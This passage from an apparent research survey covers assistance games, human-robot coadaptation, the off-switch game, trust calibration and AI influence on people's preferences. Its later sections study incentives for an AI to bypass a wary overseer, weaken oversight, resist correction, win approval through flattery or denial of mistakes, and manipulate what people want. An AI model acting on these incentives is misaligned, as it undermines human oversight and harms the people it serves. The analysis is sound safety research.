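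Let $d_H$ be the probability that she gestures left when she wants A, minus the probability that she gestures left when she wants B. Let $d_R$ be the probability that the robot does A after a left gesture, minus the probability that it does A after a right one. Their average payoff is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_H\,d_R.$$

The payoff is 1 under either convention. $d_H$ and $d_R$ are both 1 if left means A and both −1 if left means B. If the person gestures at random and the robot ignores her gestures, $d_H$ and $d_R$ are both 0 and the payoff is 0.5. Neither the person nor the robot can improve on this alone, because the product $d_H d_R$ stays at zero until both have changed.

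In this game learners are unlikely to stay stuck. If her gestures happen to lean slightly one way, the robot gains a little by leaning the same way, which gives her a reason to lean further. Suppose that each adjusts in small steps, in proportion to what it would gain, with learning rates $\eta_H$ and $\eta_R$. When the first leanings are small, the sign of

$$\sqrt{\eta_R}\,d_H+\sqrt{\eta_H}\,d_R$$

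decides which convention they reach. Say she starts at 0.02 and the robot at −0.03. If they learn equally fast, the sum is negative and left comes to mean B. If the robot learns four times as fast as she does, the sum is positive and left comes to mean A, as she was inclined to use it. The slower learner has more say over the convention, which is a reason for the robot to be the quicker one.

The poor equilibrium is harder to leave when one goal is more common. If the person wants A 70 percent of the time, a robot that always does A scores 0.7. The robot gains by doing B after a right gesture only if she makes that gesture more than 7/3 times as often when she wants B as when she wants A. A slight tendency to gesture right more often for B no longer changes the robot's best response, and while the robot ignores her gestures, she has no reason to strengthen that tendency.

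Costly mistakes can also drive learners towards a poor equilibrium. Suppose that a person and a robot hold a table and each can go left, go right or wait. If they go the same way they score 10, and if they go opposite ways they drop the table and score −30. They score 2 if both wait and 0 if only one does. An independent learner keeps an average score for each of its own actions and pays no attention to what its partner did. While the partner acts at random, going left averages

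$$\frac{10-30+0}{3}\approx-6.7,$$

and so does going right, but waiting averages about 0.7. Both therefore learn to wait. Once they do, either would lower the score from 2 to 0 by moving alone. Claus and Boutilier studied a game with this structure in 1998 and found that heavier penalties made independent learners less likely to settle on a good equilibrium.

Game theorists and biologists have also studied how signalling codes emerge through learning and evolution. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that this work offers no guarantee of reaching the best equilibrium and usually doesn't analyse how long learning takes. The one-round method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoids the problem in some games, but only if the person and the robot both arrive at the same code by reasoning.

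### A guarantee for two learners

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who both learn in an assistance game, and prove how well the pair does. The game lasts $T$ rounds. The person's goals, $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(T)}$, one per round, can follow any pattern but are fixed before play begins. In each round she sees her current goal and acts, then the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

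The assistant never sees the goal, so it can't tell what reward a different response would have earned. Unlike the robots in CIRL and the assistive bandit, it does see the reward for the response it gave, so in practice somebody would have to score each round.

They measure success by assistance regret. For a factor α between 0 and 1, this is

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

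The maximum is the reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, and the last sum is the reward the two learners earned. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learners' average reward is eventually at least about α times that of the best fixed pair. (This α is unrelated to adaptability.) Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

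In the signalling game with equally likely goals, the best joint policy earns 1 per round. A robot and a person who meet the guarantee must eventually average at least 0.63, so they can't stay at the equilibrium that earns 0.5. If the person wants A 70 percent of the time, the guarantee no longer rules out the poor equilibrium, because a robot that ignores her earns 0.7, which is above 0.63.

The factor comes from the difficulty of choosing a code when there are more goals than signals. Suppose that a person has six equally likely tastes, numbered 1 to 6, and only two gestures, and that the robot can cook three dishes:

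- X suits tastes 1, 2 and 3.
- Y suits tastes 4, 5 and 6.
- Z suits tastes 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The robot will cook one dish for each gesture. If it first picks the dish that suits the most tastes, it picks Z. Z with either X or Y suits five of the six tastes, while X and Y together suit all six.

With $k$ gestures, each dish chosen in this greedy way closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best possible set. At most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap is left at the end, which is 25 percent for two gestures and rises towards 1/e, or about 37 percent, as $k$ grows. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing to close more than 1 − 1/e of the gap is NP-hard in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an assistance game can contain this problem, even when her gestures affect the reward only through the information they give the assistant. So unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists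 expect, no learning algorithm that is efficient in every such game can guarantee a higher fraction.

This limit applies to large games. When the person and the robot have four actions each, as in the kitchen, there are $4^4 = 256$ possible robot policies, and a computer can check them all. With 20 actions each, there are $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, which is too many to check.

For general assistance games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the robot's policy as a set of pairs, with one robot reply for each thing the person might do. The person can choose the pair that best suits her goal, so the set's value for that goal is the reward from its best pair. Adding a pair never lowers this value, and it helps less when the set already contains a good one. A function with such diminishing returns is called submodular. Existing algorithms can learn to choose such sets over many rounds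 while staying within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best.

### One stable learner and one quick one

That solves the problem for a planner who controls both parties. To let the two act separately, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the person do the planning. Each round, she uses her past goals to compute one policy for herself and one for the assistant. She then follows her own policy, and the assistant has to learn its policy from the rewards.

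They prove that the pair's regret is at most

$$R_T^{\alpha,\text{ext}}(\text{planner})+R_T^{\text{track}}(\text{assistant};S)+\delta T.$$

The first term is the loss the planner would incur if the assistant always followed the plan. The second is the assistant's loss from adapting to a plan that changes up to $S$ times. The third allows for a small chance δ that the plan changes more than $S$ times.

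The bound is therefore low if the person rarely changes her policy and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. To keep her policy stable, the person uses a planner that switches policies only about $\sqrt T$ times, ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of actions. For each human action, the assistant keeps a separate record of which replies have worked well recently. It doesn't need a belief about θ or a description of the game.

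An assistant that tracks $S$ changes of plan over $T$ rounds has regret on the order of $\sqrt{TS}$. When $S\approx\sqrt T$, this is $T^{3/4}$, the rate in the main theorem. Over 10,000 rounds, that would mean about 100 changes and a regret of about 1,000, or 0.1 per round. If the plan changed every round, the bound would be $T$, so it would guarantee nothing about performance.

The person and the assistant can improve the rate to $\sqrt T$ if they agree on a code before play begins. When her plan changes, the person performs a secret sequence of actions as an alarm, then spells out the assistant's new policy. The alarm is random and long enough that she is unlikely to perform it by accident. In a game of 10,000 rounds with four actions each, the alarm takes 14 moves and the policy takes 4.

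| Growth of regret | Rounds needed to halve average regret | Rounds needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| $T^{3/4}$ | 16 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| $\sqrt T$ | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |

No pair of algorithms can guarantee a rate better than $\sqrt T$ in every game, because in games where the person has only one action, the assistant still faces an ordinary problem of learning from uncertain rewards.

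The full bounds also contain logarithms and the numbers of actions. If each player has two actions and the unstated constant is 1, the bound behind the $T^{3/4}$ rate exceeds $T$ until about 25 million rounds, and the bound with the code exceeds it until about 550,000. These are worst-case figures, and learners may do far better in an ordinary game. But people won't play for millions of rounds, and even the 680 or so rounds per person that RILI took in the game of tag are a lot to ask of someone with a new household robot.

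### What the person has to do

The theorem shows that two separate learners can coordinate, but its human updates her plan only from her own past goals, never from what the assistant did. If the assistant keeps misunderstanding her, she keeps the same plan until her past goals give her reason to change it. Only the assistant adapts to its partner, so this is not full coadaptation.

She also has to solve an optimization problem over both policies in every round, using random numbers in a way that keeps her choices stable. Few people could do that unaided. She has to do this herself because the planner requires the past goals, which only she has seen.

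Learning a joint policy would be much easier if the person told the assistant after each round what she had wanted. The assistant could then run the same planner with the same random numbers, work out its half of the policy exactly, and tell her which signals to use next. This wouldn't help someone who can't put her goals into words, which is the difficulty that assistance games are meant to model.

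The guarantee also requires that the goals not depend on earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail if an adversary picks each goal after seeing those rounds. Suppose there are three goals but only two signals, and the pair scores a point whenever the assistant guesses the goal correctly. Because the two learners choose their policies independently, in every round there is some goal they will communicate with probability at most 1/2. An adversary who picks such a goal each round holds their average score to at most 1/2, while the best fixed pair of policies could have covered the two most frequent goals and averaged at least 2/3. The learners therefore average at least 1/6 of a point per round less than the best fixed pair, however long they play.

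That loss is measured against the full reward of the best pair. If the benchmark is instead 63 percent of that reward, the same argument shows a lasting loss only when there are five or more goals.

A real person isn't an adversary, and a learner might follow her changing preferences quite well if, for example, she wants soup less often after a week of it. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might react to the robot, but it leaves open which milder reactions are manageable.

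### Letting the robot commit first

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead have the robot commit to a policy at the start of each episode and reveal it to the person, who responds with her own. The robot observes her response but never sees the reward, which stays the same throughout.

A robot that commits to its policy first removes the problem of choosing between conventions. In the signalling game, a robot that announces "left means A" will get the full payoff if the person responds optimally. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always responds optimally, the robot can play its half of an optimal policy pair and be sure of that pair's reward.

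The robot still has to find out what the reward is. In the main example, the robot and a person move a cart through a grid of 49 squares containing three rewards. The person knows where the rewards are and steers, while the robot chooses which two of the current square's doors to unlock. Each robot policy therefore gives the person a different maze.

A simplified version shows how different mazes can reveal more than repeated trips through the same one. Suppose that there are two rewards, the episode ends when she collects one, and each extra step multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. If she walks three steps further for the red reward but won't walk four, then red is worth between

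$$0.9^{-3}\approx1.37\quad\text{and}\quad0.9^{-4}\approx1.52$$

times as much as blue. Watching her repeat the three-step choice would never give the upper limit.

They prove that if the robot could create any environment, a single one would be enough for her optimal behaviour to reveal the whole reward function, up to its scale and a constant. They call this ability a very strong assumption, and a robot that only unlocks doors doesn't have it. Their practical algorithm keeps all the reward functions that fit her responses so far, picks one at random, and plays the robot's part of an optimal joint policy for it. Its average regret goes to zero if every wrong guess that leads to poor behaviour can also lead her to respond in a way that exposes the mistake.

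When the person makes mistakes, the robot can estimate her reward and her noise level together, but there may no longer be a single policy it can commit to that is best from every starting point. In simulations with such a person, the robot still lost less reward when it varied the environment than when it watched her repeatedly in the same one.

The experiments used only a simulated person, who knew the robot's whole policy before she moved. A real person would have to learn it from experience or an explanation. If the robot changed its policy after every episode to collect more information, she might never catch up. Policy changes that help the robot learn efficiently could therefore make it harder for the person to learn, and the model leaves out this effect.

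### Experiments with people

van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, tested a quick robot with stable people. Twenty-four people each moved a clothes hanger between three supports together with a robot arm. The robot didn't know which support came next, or in what order the person liked to move the hanger sideways, lower it and turn it.

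After each of nine trips, the robot updated its estimate of the person's preferences, predicted how they would respond to its latest policy, and recalculated that policy. Each person also worked with a robot that copied what they had done the last time they started from the same support. The copying robot did better than the learning robot only on the trip that repeated an earlier one with the same goal. People found the task easier with the learning robot (p = 0.006) and trusted it more (p = 0.031), but they didn't push or pull any less with it.

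The robot learned within nine trips, which took no more than four minutes, whereas the worst-case bound is millions of rounds. It could learn this fast because its designers had told it the possible goals and which features of a path might matter. The assistant in the repeated game starts without that knowledge.

The study shows much less about how the person learns, because the researchers told people to stick to their chosen preference whatever the robot did. The robot's model also assumed that people already knew its latest policy, which van der Spaa and colleagues say overestimates what people know. They leave for later work the question of how a person comes to trust a robot that is changing.

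Cross-training, which Nikolaidis and Shah introduced in 2013, gives the person a better chance to learn what the robot will do. As Kleine Büning and colleagues describe it, the person first does the task while the robot influences her surroundings and updates its estimate of the reward. They then swap roles, and the robot demonstrates what it has learned. Because she can see the robot's policy in action and correct it, the process is closer to improving in turns than to both adapting at once and failing to coordinate.

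Taking turns doesn't ensure a good result, though. In the table-carrying study, most people and their cross-trained robots settled on the same way to turn the table, but not the one with the higher reward.

Researchers have also studied mutual learning in interfaces, where a person learns to produce signals while a program learns to interpret them. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) lists a study of body-machine interfaces with 10 participants. It also lists a marble-maze study in which Lygerakis and colleagues varied how much a learning agent updated during play and between games. The marble-maze study comes close to testing how fast a robot should learn, but it had only two participants.

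In their review, Kumar and colleagues tabulate 77 studies and find that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently, sometimes interchangeably. About 84 percent of the papers they classified involved adaptation in both directions, but this doesn't show that such work is common, because they set out to select papers on two-way learning.

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, did not require the works they reviewed to include adaptation in both directions, and found much less of it. Of the 50 works, 23 involved no adaptation, 12 looked at people adapting to AI, 8 at AI adapting to people, and 7 (14 percent) at both adapting to each other. Only 11 observed more than one episode, and a study with one episode can't show whether a pair's behavior has stabilized, let alone whether their joint policy is good. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to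 cover as many mechanisms as possible, and many didn't involve robots, so the 14 percent is not an estimate for the whole field.

Moghaddam and Alipour recommend following the same partners over repeated episodes and comparing each pair with the better of its two members working alone. This comparison would expose a pair whose gestures mean nothing, because such a pair does no better than a robot that ignores the person. But it could miss other poor equilibria. In the game with six tastes, a robot that always cooks Z satisfies four of them, and a pair that uses Z and X satisfies five. That pair passes the test, and neither member can improve the result by changing only its own policy, but the best pair would satisfy all six.

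## Does a robot still have reason to defer to a person whose judgement it affects?

The fifth conclusion drawn from assistance games is that a robot has reason to defer to the person if it is unsure what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives this from a single decision. A robot can take an action worth $U$ to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but doesn't know $U$. She can always stop a robot that waits, whereas the literal robot in the block task sometimes left her with no way to correct it.

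### Why a veto is worth having

A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\max(U,0)$. That is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. The same must then be true on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect if it decides alone, acting if the average of $U$ is positive and switching off otherwise. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. This holds even if it is 99 percent sure that the action is good, although the gain is then small.

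The person's veto is valuable because it depends on $U$. If the person allowed actions with a fixed probability $c$, whether they were good or bad, the expected value of waiting would be $c\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the robot could get by deciding alone.

Real people fall somewhere between these two cases. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, the gain from waiting is

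$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work this out for a noisily rational person, with $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. (Here a larger β means more noise, the reverse of its meaning in the Boltzmann model above.) If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

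where $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to $U$. The second is what her interventions would cost if they had nothing to do with $U$. A robot that is certain of $U$ has no first term, so it gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever she makes a mistake. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

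As a made-up example, suppose that $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 2 on average. If the person allows good actions with probability $p$ and bad ones with probability $q$, waiting is worth $6p-4q$, so the gain is

$$6p - 4q - 2.$$

| Person | p | q | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
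| Approves everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wary | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

The wary person never lets a bad action through, but she blocks so many good ones that the robot does slightly better without her. The person who approves everything does no harm, but if asking carries any penalty, the robot does worse by asking her. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) finds the same in a more general model, where a person who simply trusts the AI changes the payoff only by the penalty for asking.

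### How the robot's record changes the veto

The off-switch game is played once, so $p$ and $q$ are fixed. Over repeated decisions, the person sees how the robot's earlier actions turned out and may become more or less willing to stop it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice (here, a high $q$) and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice (a low $p$).

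If a long run of good actions leads the person to stop checking, she still allows nearly all good actions ($p$ stays near 1) but allows more bad ones ($q$ rises). The robot's gain from waiting then falls towards zero but doesn't become negative. If early failures make her suspicious, $p$ falls, and once it is below 1/3 the robot does better by bypassing her, even if she never allows a bad action.

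Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how people respond to such a record. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model, and learned the right answer after each one. The researchers instructed the model to argue for correct answers on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, which the student had been unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer.

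The table shows how often students came to accept the model's answer on the fifth question. The acceptance rates for true answers, and both rates in the bottom row, can be estimated from the totals the paper reports. The last column applies the rates to the made-up example.

| Model's record | True answers accepted (p) | False answers accepted (q) | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94% | 96% | −0.2 |
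| Right half the time | 87% | 71% | 0.4 |
| Always wrong | about 50% | about 75% | about −2 |

Students who had seen the model give only correct answers accepted almost anything it said. Those who had seen only errors rejected many true answers and were not much better protected from false ones. In this example, only the students who had seen a mixture were useful judges. Each percentage rests on at most 24 answers, so the exact figures mean little, but the broader finding that a good record makes the model more persuasive than a bad one is statistically solid (p = .005).

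The effect depends on people finding out whether the model was right. When another 128 students did the same task without being told the correct answers, they accepted the model's answer about 89 percent of the time, whatever its record. People also trusted the model from the start, and its mistakes were what changed their reliance, so people can over-rely on a model without first seeing a long run of successes.

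In a third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which the student had already answered correctly and was very sure about. With feedback, it persuaded 67 percent of students if it had been right before and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Among students who saw only a one-line recommendation, which is closer to a robot proposing an action, the figures were 25 and 6 percent. A good record therefore raised $q$ even when people had good grounds for a veto, but the increase was much smaller when the model gave no arguments.

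Professional experience only partly protects people's judgement from a machine's influence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct. When it later made wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced readers. All the radiologists saw the correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

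The evidence that failures reduce reliance is more mixed. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people doing construction-style tasks became less willing to give the robot work again after as few as two errors. But in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that at one point swerved into the next lane. Their trust fell at once and then recovered fully, and an early failure reduced it no more than a late one. They watched the road more closely during the failure and relaxed as soon as it ended.

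People who rely more on a robot may also change how they supervise it rather than stop supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. If these users interrupt at the right moments, they may have a lower $q$ than someone who clicks "approve" every time.

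### Should a robot bypass a wary person?

The figure of −0.2, which seems to give the robot a reason to ignore the wary person, assumes that the robot still believes 60 percent of its actions are good. But its own failures made her wary, and those failures are evidence about the robot too. If it lowers its estimate to 50 percent, acting alone is worth 0 and waiting for her is worth 1.5. Waiting is better at any estimate below about 59 percent.

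A robot that looks ahead has another reason to wait. Suppose the wary person's $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.9 once she allows an action that turns out well. The probability that the action is good and she allows it is $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. Waiting would then gain 3.4 on each later decision, so waiting now adds about 0.61 to the expected value of every later decision and loses 0.2 on the current one. If acting without her wouldn't raise $p$, one later decision is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

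Both replies assume that the robot's beliefs are reasonable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts an objection by Carey that a robot with a wrong prior about the person's rationality or values can resist correction even within this framework. A robot that is overconfident about its own actions would dismiss its failures as bad luck and conclude that the person is making the mistakes.

The off-switch result also assumes that her decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Even a robot that never disables the switch could gradually weaken her oversight, so *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which extends the game to many steps, adds a separate limit on such weakening.

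### A better judge or a more lenient one

Once the robot can affect $p$ and $q$, its designers' choice of reward matters. In an assistance game, the robot's reward is the person's actual reward, which in the example averages $6p-4q$ per decision if the robot waits. Designers often can't measure this reward, so they might train the robot on her approval, which she gives with probability $0.6p+0.4q$.

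| Person | Actual reward | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Wary | 1.8 | 18% |
| Perfect judge | 6 | 60% |
| Approves everything | 2 | 100% |

With a wary person, both robots benefit from winning her confidence, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart. Their incentives differ once she allows most good actions. If $q$ then rises by 0.1, the first robot loses 0.4 points per decision, while the second robot's approval rises by 4 percentage points. The first robot therefore has reason to show her its doubts and how its actions turned out, while the second has reason to hide both.

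Some ways of gaining approval do seem to work by making people more lenient. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports that after a delivery robot failed, denying the mistake preserved high trust better than other responses, because it led people to blame something else. A long explanation was the most likely to repair low trust. The paper advises against denial when the robot is at fault, but a robot trained only to maintain trust would learn to use it. Its high ratings, like those in the table-carrying study, would then prove little.

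Designers could ask for approval after the person has seen the results. This would help with mistakes that become obvious, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on real conversations that people rated favourably even though their beliefs or values became less aligned with reality.

A robot rewarded according to the person's actual reward won't necessarily try to improve her judgement either. If it wrongly believes that 95 percent of its actions are good, it expects 9 points from someone who approves everything and about 7.6 from a careful person with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$. It would then encourage her to be lenient, believing that this would benefit her.

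### When the person's preferences change too

So far, $U$ has been fixed and only her judgement of it has changed, which is why one judge can be called better than another. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that can change what the person wants. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that defers to Alice still has to decide whether to follow her earlier or her later preferences.

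Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a).$$

Unlike in CIRL, the AI's action $a$ can change θ as well as the state of the world. Besides preferences, θ includes beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea and scores the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the AI does nothing he returns to his original state. Counting inaction at first as 0, and letting Bob score each moment as he then feels, three showings earn

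$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100.$$

An AI that maximizes this total over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob. The objective doesn't include changing him, but his preferences are part of the environment, and the AI does better by shifting them to ones it can easily satisfy. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize engagement over time have this kind of objective.

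A more general theorem covers cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change from the first to the second. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could before, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon.

The off-switch argument doesn't rule out a robot that obeys every veto but still gains by influencing the person who gives it. Suppose the robot asks Bob's permission before each showing. He refuses the first, but if something else changes his mind before the next request, he allows all the rest.

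Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count:

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at the time | Can reward making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Ignores any objection she had before the change |
| Initial | Those she started with | Can lock them in |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
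| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Can still reward quick influence |
| Privileged | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Using Bob's final preferences is even worse for him than using his current ones, because a single showing is then enough to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues see a similar objective in the usual training of language models on human ratings, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

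An AI that serves Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer, the AI will keep him one, and will pull him back if he ever changes his mind. Serving people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet but will hate it once he is one. An AI serving his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him writing, although by then he scores each step at −10.

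The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, requires the AI's policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it picks one that no other improves on. This allows influence that all the person's possible selves would welcome. But Bob's two selves disagree, so the AI may do nothing.

### Can we tell learning from manipulation?

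Designers might try to avoid the problem by having the AI plan only for the short term. This removes some forms of influence, because the AI has no time to carry them out or benefit from them. But it also makes the AI ignore harms that appear later. Clickbait gets more attention now and makes people distrust the recommendations afterwards, so only an AI that plans further ahead has reason to avoid it.

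Banning all influence would rule out too much. People use tutors and therapists because they want to change, and a person who learns what a robot can do has also been influenced by it. A ban therefore needs a way to distinguish learning from manipulation.

When the robot influences her judgement of something with a right answer, we can test whether she has learned. Learning should raise $p$ without raising $q$, or lower $q$ without lowering $p$. If both rise, she may only have become more compliant. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares several ways of presenting AI advice that was correct 75 percent of the time. People accepted 67.8 percent of correct advice and 56.2 percent of wrong advice with one presentation, and 77.4 and 64.6 percent with another. With the second, they were more willing to follow the AI but not noticeably better at spotting its errors.

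This test requires someone to know which advice was correct. It also can't detect a change in what she values, because then there is no fixed $U$ to check her decisions against.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone may not settle such cases. One could replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with swimming lessons that a child dreads at first and later loves. The states, actions and rewards could be the same, yet most people would approve of the influence on the child. The child's later enjoyment can't explain the difference, because Bob is happy with his new beliefs too.

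It seems right to consider how the change came about, including whether the AI deceived the person or hid something she would have wanted to know. But the model would then have to represent those facts, and someone would have to decide which of them matter. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people express preferences about the changes themselves, which their model doesn't directly allow.

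The robot could then ask for permission before it influences her, while she still has her original preferences. That would protect Bob, who would refuse. But the child would also refuse the swimming lessons, and Derek would agree to become a poet.
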